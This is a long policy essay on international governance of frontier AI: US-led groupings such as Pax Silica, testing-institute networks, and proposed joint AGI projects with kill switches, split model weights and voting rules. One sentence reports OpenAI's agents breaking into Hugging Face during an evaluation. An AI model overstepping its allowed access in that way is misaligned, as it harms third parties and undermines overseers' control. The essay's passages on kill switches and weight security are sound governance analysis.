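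The United Arab Emirates is a partial exception to American control of the agenda. According to Middle East AI News, it joined early to influence the rules before they became fixed, and it proposed a platform for verifying where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. But the platform would give Washington a better way to check on chip buyers, including the UAE itself. Helberg had said in January that the United States was looking for ways to export more while preventing leaks, so the proposal made sense for a country that wants chips and did little to challenge American priorities.

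#### The money

Pax Silica has no membership dues. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bean names Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati company Mubadala as proposed investors. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that links to the official records, could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

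The Panama project has a similar gap. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it, but the public grant listing showed estimated funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times cautions that this does not prove the money was unavailable. Bean puts the offer at $50 billion, which must be a slip because it is a thousand times the ceiling in the listing.

Even if Washington pays the whole $250 million, that sum will be less than a quarter of what CERN's members are contributing in 2026 alone. It would not buy partners a share in anything comparable to a frontier AI laboratory. Because the public money is American, Congress and the State Department will decide how to spend it.

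### The San Francisco declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. The ten original signers were fewer than half of Pax Silica's members, which suggests an inner group is forming.

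This text is more specific than the first. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's release, describes two shared definitions. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure covers ports, energy networks, communications and the digital systems that coordinate them. The signers also proposed five working groups:

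- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in major industries
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

Helberg had asked for nearly all of this ten months earlier. In January he said the partners needed a shared understanding of what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so that Americans would not suddenly find a foreign military owning an ally's biggest port. He also promised working groups and a "pro-innovation agenda". This is good evidence that the United States sets the agenda, although a partner may have wanted the same things for its own reasons. Japan and Australia, for example, had worried about Chinese control of minerals for years before Pax Silica existed.

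The vocabulary is American too. In September the Trump administration told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the new term appears in Times of Oman's list of the working groups. It also appears in the White House's account of the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on AI in science that 16 other countries endorsed in October, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Accepting a word commits a government to very little, so this shows deference more than control.

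The new text is no more binding than the old one. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-style duties, and that any measures will depend on later decisions by the participants. The definitions could still have practical effects, because once ten governments agree that a technology is sensitive, Washington can more easily ask the other nine to restrict its export, and a government that refuses has to explain why it signed. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signers an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising the AI supply chain.

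### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which was the first chair. Under the network's mission statement, members commit to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to help countries with less expertise take part. The statement gives the network no authority over any developer. Members run joint tests to compare their methods. Each member pays for its own institute.

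In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's AI Security Institute became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and presents the network as a scientific body that studies how to measure what models can do. The US Commerce Department had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, four months after Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. This order suggests that the other members were not simply following Washington.

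A state that doesn't lead in AI can therefore coordinate a grouping that includes the leader, at least when the work depends on expertise and the rules don't affect anything valuable. But coordinating the network didn't give Britain the right to see new models. Mythos 5.1, for example, was released without a British test.

### China's proposed organisation

Speaking in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters and presented the body as open to all countries, with a focus on developing ones. President Xi Jinping promoted it again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. At the end of 2025 it was still a proposal, and China had not published a charter with rules on votes, contributions or access to models. Brookings'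 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries' diplomacy moved further apart the following year.

Open membership and a Chinese headquarters would give China some of the advantages that the United States has in Pax Silica. China would host the staff and could offer members Chinese models and data centres. A country that could get good technology this way would have a better alternative when dealing with the United States, even if it never joined. But most of the best Chinese models already have open weights, so governments can use them without joining. China would have to offer members something more, such as computing capacity or early access, to gain much influence.

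### Appeals without the leading state

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier AI. The signers included the leaders of Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. They asked for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

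None of the named signers among the 21 has a frontier developer of its own, so the group was asking for rules that would fall mainly on other countries' companies. That makes strict rules easier for them to request, but it does not make the request unreasonable, since an escaped or misused model could harm them too.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outside testing is needed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. President Macron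 got two of the leading developers to sign, which the 21 governments had not tried to do, but the text is much weaker.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General can propose negotiations but cannot compel states to join them. Guterres' term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. If the framework needed a binding Security Council decision, the United States and China could each veto it.

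Britain may yet produce an agreement that falls between these appeals and the American groupings. It signed the San Francisco declaration and stayed out of the September statement, but Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain holds the G20 presidency. The G20 includes both the United States and China.

### The White House Accord

A week after the 21-country statement, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,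 called the pact "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

The accord is voluntary, and under its terms, as Basu sums them up, the companies police themselves. But unlike the Paris Call, it now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027.

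Foreign governments thus got a version of one thing the 21 had requested, assessment by outsiders, but had no say in who the outsiders would be or what they would look for. There is little reason to think the statement caused the accord, which followed a summer of serious security failures at American laboratories. It matters for bargaining that Washington could deal with most of the world's leading developers in one room without any ally's consent, whereas it needed foreign ground stations in the satellite negotiations. An ally that wants stricter audits of American models has to persuade either the White House or the companies, and it has no seat in the arrangement between them.

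### Does the leader's presence decide the agenda?

These cases seem to show that groupings that include the leading state control valuable inputs but follow its agenda, while those without it ask for more and can enforce less. The claim about the agenda holds up fairly well. At least seven signers of the September statement had already signed the Pax Silica declaration: Australia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission. The declaration, signed with the United States in the chair, does not mention safety testing, while the September statement, signed without the United States, calls for testing to be mandatory. Differences between the signers cannot explain this, because the same seven signed both texts.

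Other things had changed, though. Pax Silica is about supply chains, so testing is not an obvious subject for it. And in July, after the governments had joined, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, which gave the governments a new reason to ask for stricter rules in September.

Pax Silica's members have chips, minerals and machines, but Pax Silica itself controls none of them. Each government sets its own export policy, and the companies keep control of their factories. The testing network includes the leader in AI but has no valuable inputs, unless expertise counts as one.

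Enforcement depends even less on the grouping. On paper, neither the San Francisco declaration nor the September statement is enforceable. The United States can compel companies because it has export controls and jurisdiction over the developers, and it would have both without Pax Silica. When it used those powers in June, it did not act through Pax Silica or ask its partners' permission.

The EU is the clearest exception among groups of states that don't lead in AI. It can fine American developers under the AI Act because its members gave up some of their own authority to common institutions decades ago and because its market is large. The 21 governments could get part of the same effect by making testing a condition of sale in their own markets. A company might not take the trouble to meet a separate test for a market as small as Canada, Australia or Norway, so these countries would do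 better to adopt one common test with the EU. They would also have to be willing to go without a model that failed it.

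## Proposed designs: a project led by the United States

No grouping that governments have formed so far gives an ally a vote on how an American company trains or releases a frontier model. Two detailed proposals would bring allies closer to those decisions while leaving the United States in charge. The first, which Forethought published in January 2026, offers allies votes, equity and some physical control over the computers. The second, which Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge made in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers them access and consultation but no votes.

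### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought wants the project to have at least a brief monopoly on building AGI, so that it can pause at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Forethought also wants to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But the plan has to be acceptable to the US government, so it gives the United States a majority from the start.

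The nine founders are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries in the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States holds 52% of the equity and the other eight share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. The project sells the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

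Although Taiwan makes the chips, Forethought leaves it out of the founding members because it hopes that China will join later. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for providing chip factories. Forethought presumes that the United States would reject China as a founder, but China could also buy shares. France, which pushed hardest for European independence in rockets and uranium, would also have to buy in later.

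The project hires one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and owns what they produce. Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If costs keep rising as they have, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If that cost were divided in proportion to equity, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders would together pay $150 billion.

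#### The ban on outside training

In outline, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty, however, lets a member train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to do much AI research by itself. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives the reasoning: if it is technically possible to limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, doing so could win over industry and reduce the incentive to race.

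*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that if governments made a serious effort, they could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. But measuring how much computing a member uses is easier than proving what a finished model cannot do.

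The project can also change the 10<sup>27</sup> limit. The draft does not list this among the project's major decisions, so a simple majority, which the United States has, would seem to be enough. The United States could then decide how large a model its partners may train at home.

Non-member countries are in good standing if they verifiably obey the same limit and do not attack members. They get a share of the profits, can buy access to some models, and are promised that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members lose AI-related trade. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power, because a country might comply willingly and still wish that nobody had founded the project.

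### The voting arithmetic

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass or block any of them. Major decisions need both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, according to the plan's summary. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

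The United States might initially be able to make major decisions alone. The founders may be the only shareholders at the start, which would give it 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, more than the required two-thirds. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need support from others, because a major decision would take 66.7 of 100 votes. The nine founders have 67 between them, so without outside support they could barely pass one, and would fail if they lost any founder with more than a third of a vote.

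| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | American share | Extra votes the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders' and those of countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' and the 23%, if countries buy it all | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |

The second row matters because the draft does not make clear whether countries in good standing can vote. It ties votes to equity but does not list a vote among these countries' benefits. Either way, the United States keeps two-thirds of the votes until the total passes 78. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would keep its two-thirds permanently, assuming that shares without votes are not counted in the total. The list of major decisions does not include selling the next batch of shares, so the United States could decide how fast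 to dilute its own power.

The founders' consent is therefore the effective limit on American power. Six of the nine must agree, so the United States needs five partners and any four founders can block a decision. Even if all five members of the Five Eyes agree, they need one of the chip countries. The four chip countries (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) can block a decision together, and so can Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. When only the founders hold shares, the six-founder requirement cuts American power over major decisions from 100% to 44% on the Shapley-Shubik index. Each of the other founders has about 7%.

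The draft treaty leaves this condition out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought's explanation relies on both conditions to restrain the United States. But if governments signed the treaty as drafted, the United States could amend it alone on the first day. If China later bought the whole 23%, it and the United States could pass any major decision even if all eight other founders opposed it. Intelsat's interim agreement avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's.

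The rule for board seats has a smaller flaw. A country needs more than 1% of the investment to have a seat. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%, and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, would get close to 1%.

#### Interim terms

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the terms should be temporary. If AI capability jumped suddenly enough, the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government, and people would design a better one later, with more thought and AGI's help. The note also favours fixed votes, because a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens if votes followed population.

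Renegotiating after AGI arrives would suit the leading state if AGI widens its lead, because its partners would then have the least to offer. The draft sets a deadline for agreeing lasting terms but has no provision for missing it. When Intelsat's members missed their deadline, the interim agreement stayed in force, which favoured the United States. The partners would be safer if the American vote share fell automatically at the deadline.

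### Devices against American defection

Votes would not stop a government willing to seize the project once it had AGI. Forethought therefore adds data centres abroad, shared kill switches and split model weights as physical safeguards.

#### Data centres abroad

Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founders' territory. If the United States broke away, it would lose access to the chips abroad, and its former partners could continue the project there.

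The harm to the United States from losing half the chips would depend on how quickly it could replace them. If it could double its remaining stock in a year, the loss would set it back by about a year. If its advantage came mainly from better training methods, the remaining half might be enough. The partners would also need people who could use their half of the chips. Urenco's members could have carried on separately because each had its own centrifuge experts, but Forethought's draft does not require the contractor to train engineers from every founder.

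Belfield prefers to keep the computers close together. He cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. The experiment is weak evidence about today's methods and much larger models, but he also expects a spread-out project to be harder to secure and monitor.

#### Kill switches

The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Forethought does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, any of the nine governments could stop a trillion-dollar project by mistake or to extract a concession. If all nine had to agree, the other eight could not use the switches without the consent of the United States.

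The newsletter version of the plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, concedes in a footnote that the United States might well refuse such switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. But an ally that destroyed its chips would lose its own computing power and leave the American chips running.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a harsher arrangement between the United States and China, in which each could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. Much of its criticism also applies to arrangements between allies. Detecting a violation could take days, and by then the violator might have copied the weights to another site, secretly disabled the switches or sent troops to guard the buildings.

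The note's main concern is that leaders would not act. Destroying the data centres would cause immediate and certain economic harm without restoring anyone's lost position. The decision would be even harder for an ally than for China. A Japanese prime minister, for example, would be shutting down services that Japanese companies use, in order to punish the country that defends Japan. The note suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval, which few parliaments would accept.

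Chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed approval would make hesitation less of a problem, because a partner that objected would only have to withhold its approval. Belfield describes such chips as a way to discourage smuggling. However, American companies design most advanced AI chips and would be well placed to find a way around the approval requirement.

#### Split model weights

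The plan divides the model weights among the nine founders, at least six of whom must cooperate to decrypt them. Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret. One holder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. To require six of the nine founders, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine and gives each founder one point. The founders would probably split a short key that unlocks the weights, because the weights themselves are enormous.

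Secret sharing protects a model while it is stored, but a computer has to decrypt the model to run it, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy it. The computers that train the model also have the weights before anyone can split the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt weights during training, but presents this as a way to delay or control deployment rather than a full safeguard.

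The hardware for protecting model weights is not ready either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that even the most advanced protected systems depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. It proposes a single purpose-built device with few ways for an attacker to get in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights at a few sites, with insider protections that other parties can check. In a US-led project, the insider could be the government that hosts the data centre. The paper also warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years.

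#### If the lead grows

If the American lead grew, split weights would lose their value fastest, because they protect only existing models. A contractor that knew how to train a better model could do so outside the project without anyone's key. Data centres abroad would remain useful as long as the United States was short of chips. Kill switches might still work technically, but the partners would become less willing to use them as they grew more dependent on the project. The founders would have to install every safeguard early, because the United States would have less reason to allow them as its lead grew.

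### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's main model for the project is the F-35 programme. He considered consensus, one vote per state and weighted voting, and concluded that each risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting the other participants, who could complain or leave.

| Term | Forethought | Belfield |
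|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders, with later places for other countries and large companies | The United States, democratic allies including Taiwan, and leading companies |
| Votes | By equity, plus founders' consent on major decisions | None for allies |
| Funding | In proportion to equity, in money or in kind | Governments, companies and investors, in stages |
| Data centres | Half in the United States | All in the United States |
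| Access | Shared control of the weights | Queries, or weights held by a licensed body in each country |
| Rivals | Large training runs need permission | The partnership gets the newest chips first |
| New terms | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | A fresh funding decision every one or two years |

The partnership would grow in five phases. First, governments agree on money, partners and a site, and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it exists. Second, the project builds a cluster and trains a frontier model under strict safety and security rules. Third, members decide whether to pay for a larger cluster, and repeat this decision with each generation. Fourth, the remaining private and national projects join. Fifth, the partnership negotiates monitoring arrangements with adversaries, above all China, which it would not admit because of the risk of theft.

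The fourth phase relies mainly on chip allocation to bring companies into the partnership. Companies may still train models privately, but chipmakers sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a set period. Other buyers get them after the partnership has moved on to the next generation. A company that always received its chips a generation late would struggle to stay at the frontier, so it would have a strong reason to join.

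This works only if the members control the supply of the best chips and can persuade the chipmakers to cooperate. Nvidia would have to turn away some of its best customers, and Forethought points out that the company has already lobbied successfully against American export controls.

The allies also lose bargaining power after the third phase. Until then, each new cluster needs new money, so an ally that dislikes its terms can refuse to pay. In the fourth phase, an ally that left could lose access to the newest chips as well as the model, and its earlier payments would already have been spent on buildings in the United States. Allies should therefore get their rights to the weights in writing before the fourth phase begins. Britain got its assurances on operating the F-35 by threatening to leave while it still could.

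Belfield ranks an allied project above private and purely national ones for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but below both for feasibility. He acknowledges that it would be more bureaucratic than the market and might reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one, leaving less room for different approaches. Protection against hostile states would mean intrusive vetting and work in windowless rooms, which would put off many researchers. He also acknowledges that the United States might not want to share.

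### Why Washington might agree

Forethought's main arguments for American membership are shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Cost sharing is a fairly weak reason, because the other founders would provide only 15% of the capital. If Washington mainly wanted foreign money, it could let foreigners buy shares in existing companies, as the Open Global Investment proposal would. Many of the best foreign researchers already work in the United States. The supply chain is a better reason. Partners could guarantee American buyers priority and refuse to supply countries that broke the training limit. But Washington already gets some of this through export controls and Pax Silica, without giving other countries a vote.

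Forethought thinks the prospects for a joint project between the United States and its allies depend on whether American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. If they don't, sharing costs matters more. If they do, they may pay much more to secure their position, and allies may take greater risks to avoid being left powerless. Forethought considers a joint project more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but thinks they probably won't. Leaders who do expect one could also decide to go alone, since a country that expects to win everything has little to gain from partners.

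#### The threats allies could make

The allies' most damaging options would be to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the United States or, worse still, to sell them to China. But the allies' own companies would suffer first, the effect on existing American models would be slow, and Japan and South Korea rely on American protection. No ally is known to have threatened either step during the 2026 access dispute, despite having an obvious reason to.

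Forethought also suggests that allies could forbid their citizens to work on American projects. A democracy would struggle to enforce this against a researcher who has lived in California for ten years. Closing markets to American AI is a more credible threat, at least from the EU, which has a large market and a law it can use. Closing the market would still deprive European companies of the best models.

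The list includes cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. A rival might consider these, but it is hard to imagine an ally doing so. The attacker would also need to know when to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that visible signs such as chips and data centres probably do not predict a breakthrough accurately.

Allies could instead threaten to build a competing project. Belfield imagines one with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. It might not catch up with the United States, but diverting those resources would slow an American project relative to China's. He regards this as the allies' second choice and doubts that the East Asian members would risk losing American protection.

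Even an allied project that stayed slightly behind the frontier would worry the US government. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht discussed an allied open-weight model four months behind the frontier. American defenders would have only four months to prepare before everyone had the same dangerous abilities, and American companies could lose revenue. Threatening to build such a model therefore gives allies some leverage, but it could also lead the United States to treat them as a problem to be contained.

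Forethought replies that the threats need not be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States. The draft treaty's voting clause does require little, but founders' consent, kill switches and split weights could stop a president from using a model he believed the country needed. The allies would therefore need the strongest threats to secure these terms, which would protect them best.

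### Objections and replies

Bureaucracy is the most practical objection. Forethought answers that other countries would influence only a small number of decisions, leaving the United States to run the project from day to day. This would work for a choice such as which company to hire. But deploying a model is a major decision, and Anthropic announced new versions of its strongest models four times between April and November 2026. The founders could avoid a vote every two months by approving general conditions for release and voting only on exceptions.

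Involving more governments increases the number of people who could leak or steal secrets. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. He replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its allies, and that American security agencies would guard the clusters. This reply only partly applies to Forethought's proposal, because half of the data centres would be abroad and four of the founding members are outside the Five Eyes. Each safeguard against the United States also gives outsiders more places to attack.

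Forethought has argued both sides of the debate over concentrated power. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, with little confidence, that merging Western projects would probably be harmful. Competing companies can expose one another's misconduct and have to offer customers good access. A single project could keep some of these benefits by letting many firms adapt and sell its models, but it could later reverse that policy. Forethought asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

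Forethought later replied that a government would probably take over a private AGI project anyway, perhaps in haste and without partners. In an allied project, the other governments could restrain one that became authoritarian. This is a good argument for preferring an allied project to a purely American one, but a much weaker argument for preferring it to several well-regulated companies. The plan's author has also since become more doubtful about it, and now thinks it more likely than before that AI research will speed up only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems behave as intended.

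The last objection is that most of humanity would have no say. Forethought accepts this and defends the plan as perhaps the best that the United States would agree to. *AGI and World Government* adds that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going on to include all eight billion multiplies it by only 80. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

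The ratio shows that avoiding a dictator matters most if the aim is a variety of moral views. Avoiding one doesn't protect the people left out if their interests conflict with the members'. To protect them, the plan relies on promises and the reserved 10% of the equity. India would receive about 1% of the total equity, mostly because of its population, and a country of five million people would receive about 0.03%. Neither would have a seat on the board unless it invested, while New Zealand would be one of the nine founders whose consent counts.

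## Proposed designs: a partnership without the leader, and shares in the leading companies

Both American-led designs depend on the United States agreeing to share its lead. States that don't expect it to agree could build frontier models without the United States, or buy shares in the companies that already build them.

### Building together

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for bridge powers to get frontier AI, looking for one that avoids both dependency and weakness.

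| Strategy | Distance from the frontier | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | The supplier can refuse service | Low at first |
| Adopt open-weight models | More than six months behind, perhaps further in future | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Back a national company | Behind | Partial, since the company may need foreign owners | High, and each country repeats it |
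| Form a partnership | Could reach the frontier | Members share it | Members share it |

The comparison favors the partnership because it assumes the partnership would succeed, but rates the other strategies on how they work now.

Members would pool computing power, researchers and data. Most training text is already public, so pooling data would mainly save money on the labels and answers that companies pay experts to write. Researchers may be harder to get. The blueprint relies on good salaries and an ethical mission to bring them home. Meta can outbid almost any government, yet according to the blueprint it seems to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers.

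The blueprint names no members and proposes no voting rule. It recommends a few core sites, fewer than there are member states, so some states would pay for sites in other countries, as Eurodif's minority partners did. It also recommends managers who can act quickly under government supervision. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their licences could be equal or depend on their contributions. For states without a site, a copy of the weights would probably be worth more than a vote, but the blueprint leaves that question to the founders.

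#### CERN, Airbus and smaller pools

"CERN for AI" is a popular label for such a project, but it specifies very little about how the project would work. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage admits that his own definition leaves open which countries would take part, what they would get for joining and how they would make decisions.

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a partnership that would start with the EU, the wider European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Governments would have ultimate control, with advice from two expert boards. Later members could join at a lower tier without access to sensitive technology, whereas CERN itself has to publish its results.

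The project would be set up as a Joint Undertaking, a research body that the EU can create under its existing treaties, which would save years of negotiation. But only EU institutions could change the founding regulation. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be joining on terms that the EU controls, so the consortium could have a dominant member even without the United States.

Public AI's *Airbus for AI* takes the European aircraft maker as its precedent. An article in the Dhaka Courier describes the plan as a public-private international laboratory that would carry out the first and most expensive stage of training for a family of open-source models. States that paid nothing could presumably use these models too, which gives governments less reason to pay. Airbus, by contrast, could charge for its aircraft. Its backers also had to be patient, because Airbus began in 1970 and did not deliver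 more aircraft than Boeing until 2003.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) attributes Airbus's success to things many joint projects lack: a company with its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery, and customers who had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

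Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, and build their own applications on top. They would concentrate on systems such as power grids, hospitals and railways, where a buyer may reject Chinese equipment at any price. They would not try to compete with the United States across all of AI. The first project could grow out of Noetra, a Japanese effort with 44 investors to build models for robots and industry.

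Access to shared technology would depend on what each member contributed. Large allocations would need a supermajority, which is meant to prevent any one member from dominating decisions or blocking them. Whether it would do so depends on how the charter distributes votes, which Brookings does not specify. If votes followed economic size and the EU voted as one, it would have about three-quarters of the votes and could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. Members could still run national projects and make deals with American or Chinese firms, provided they did not divert shared assets.

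Much of the money would come from government purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Just 0.5% of that is €10 billion, as much as the EU and its members have offered in public money for their planned AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres). World Trade Organization rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, though Brookings thinks security exceptions would leave some room.

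#### Britain's choice

Britain would be an obvious member. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* reports that researchers urged Parliament in July 2026 to pursue a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also calls for Britain to promote cooperation among middle powers, which it says increasingly see the need for it. The British government had already said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

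Britain also has more to lose than most countries, because its testing institute gets unusually good access to American models. British Progress's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends making Britain's continued access useful to Washington and the American laboratories, while preparing to manage without it. A consortium would help Britain prepare but could endanger that access.

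Another Chatham House paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), suggests that for many states the most coherent strategy is to commit fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access. The June 2026 ban makes such a guarantee hard to trust, since even Britain could not get an exemption.

### Whether the partners could reach the frontier

The blueprint projects the cost of the largest training run and the largest computing cluster by extending past trends.

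| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Largest cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

A cluster and one training run in 2028 would together cost about $27 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. The International Center for Future Generations proposed spending more than that, €30–35 billion over three years, on computing for a "CERN for AI".

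They might not be able to afford a laboratory's other costs, which include experiments, failed runs and the following model. The projections may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their method has significant limitations, and they cite Anthropic's chief executive, who expected training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own figure. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and puts the cost of its own narrower plan at several hundred billion dollars over several years.

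The chip figures are just as mixed. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the American total of 1,079,000. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If all 79,000 had done nothing else for 100 days, running at 40% of full speed, they would have performed about 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to train one model well over California's threshold for a frontier model. The American chips could have done the same work in about a week.

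The six countries would not control many of those chips. The University of Oxford researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software and could disable the servers from abroad. The 4% probably comes from different data or a later date than the blueprint's count, because 4% of the world total would give Britain alone nearly three-quarters of the six countries' chips. If the ratio of controlled to hosted chips is even roughly right, the partnership would start with far fewer than 79,000.

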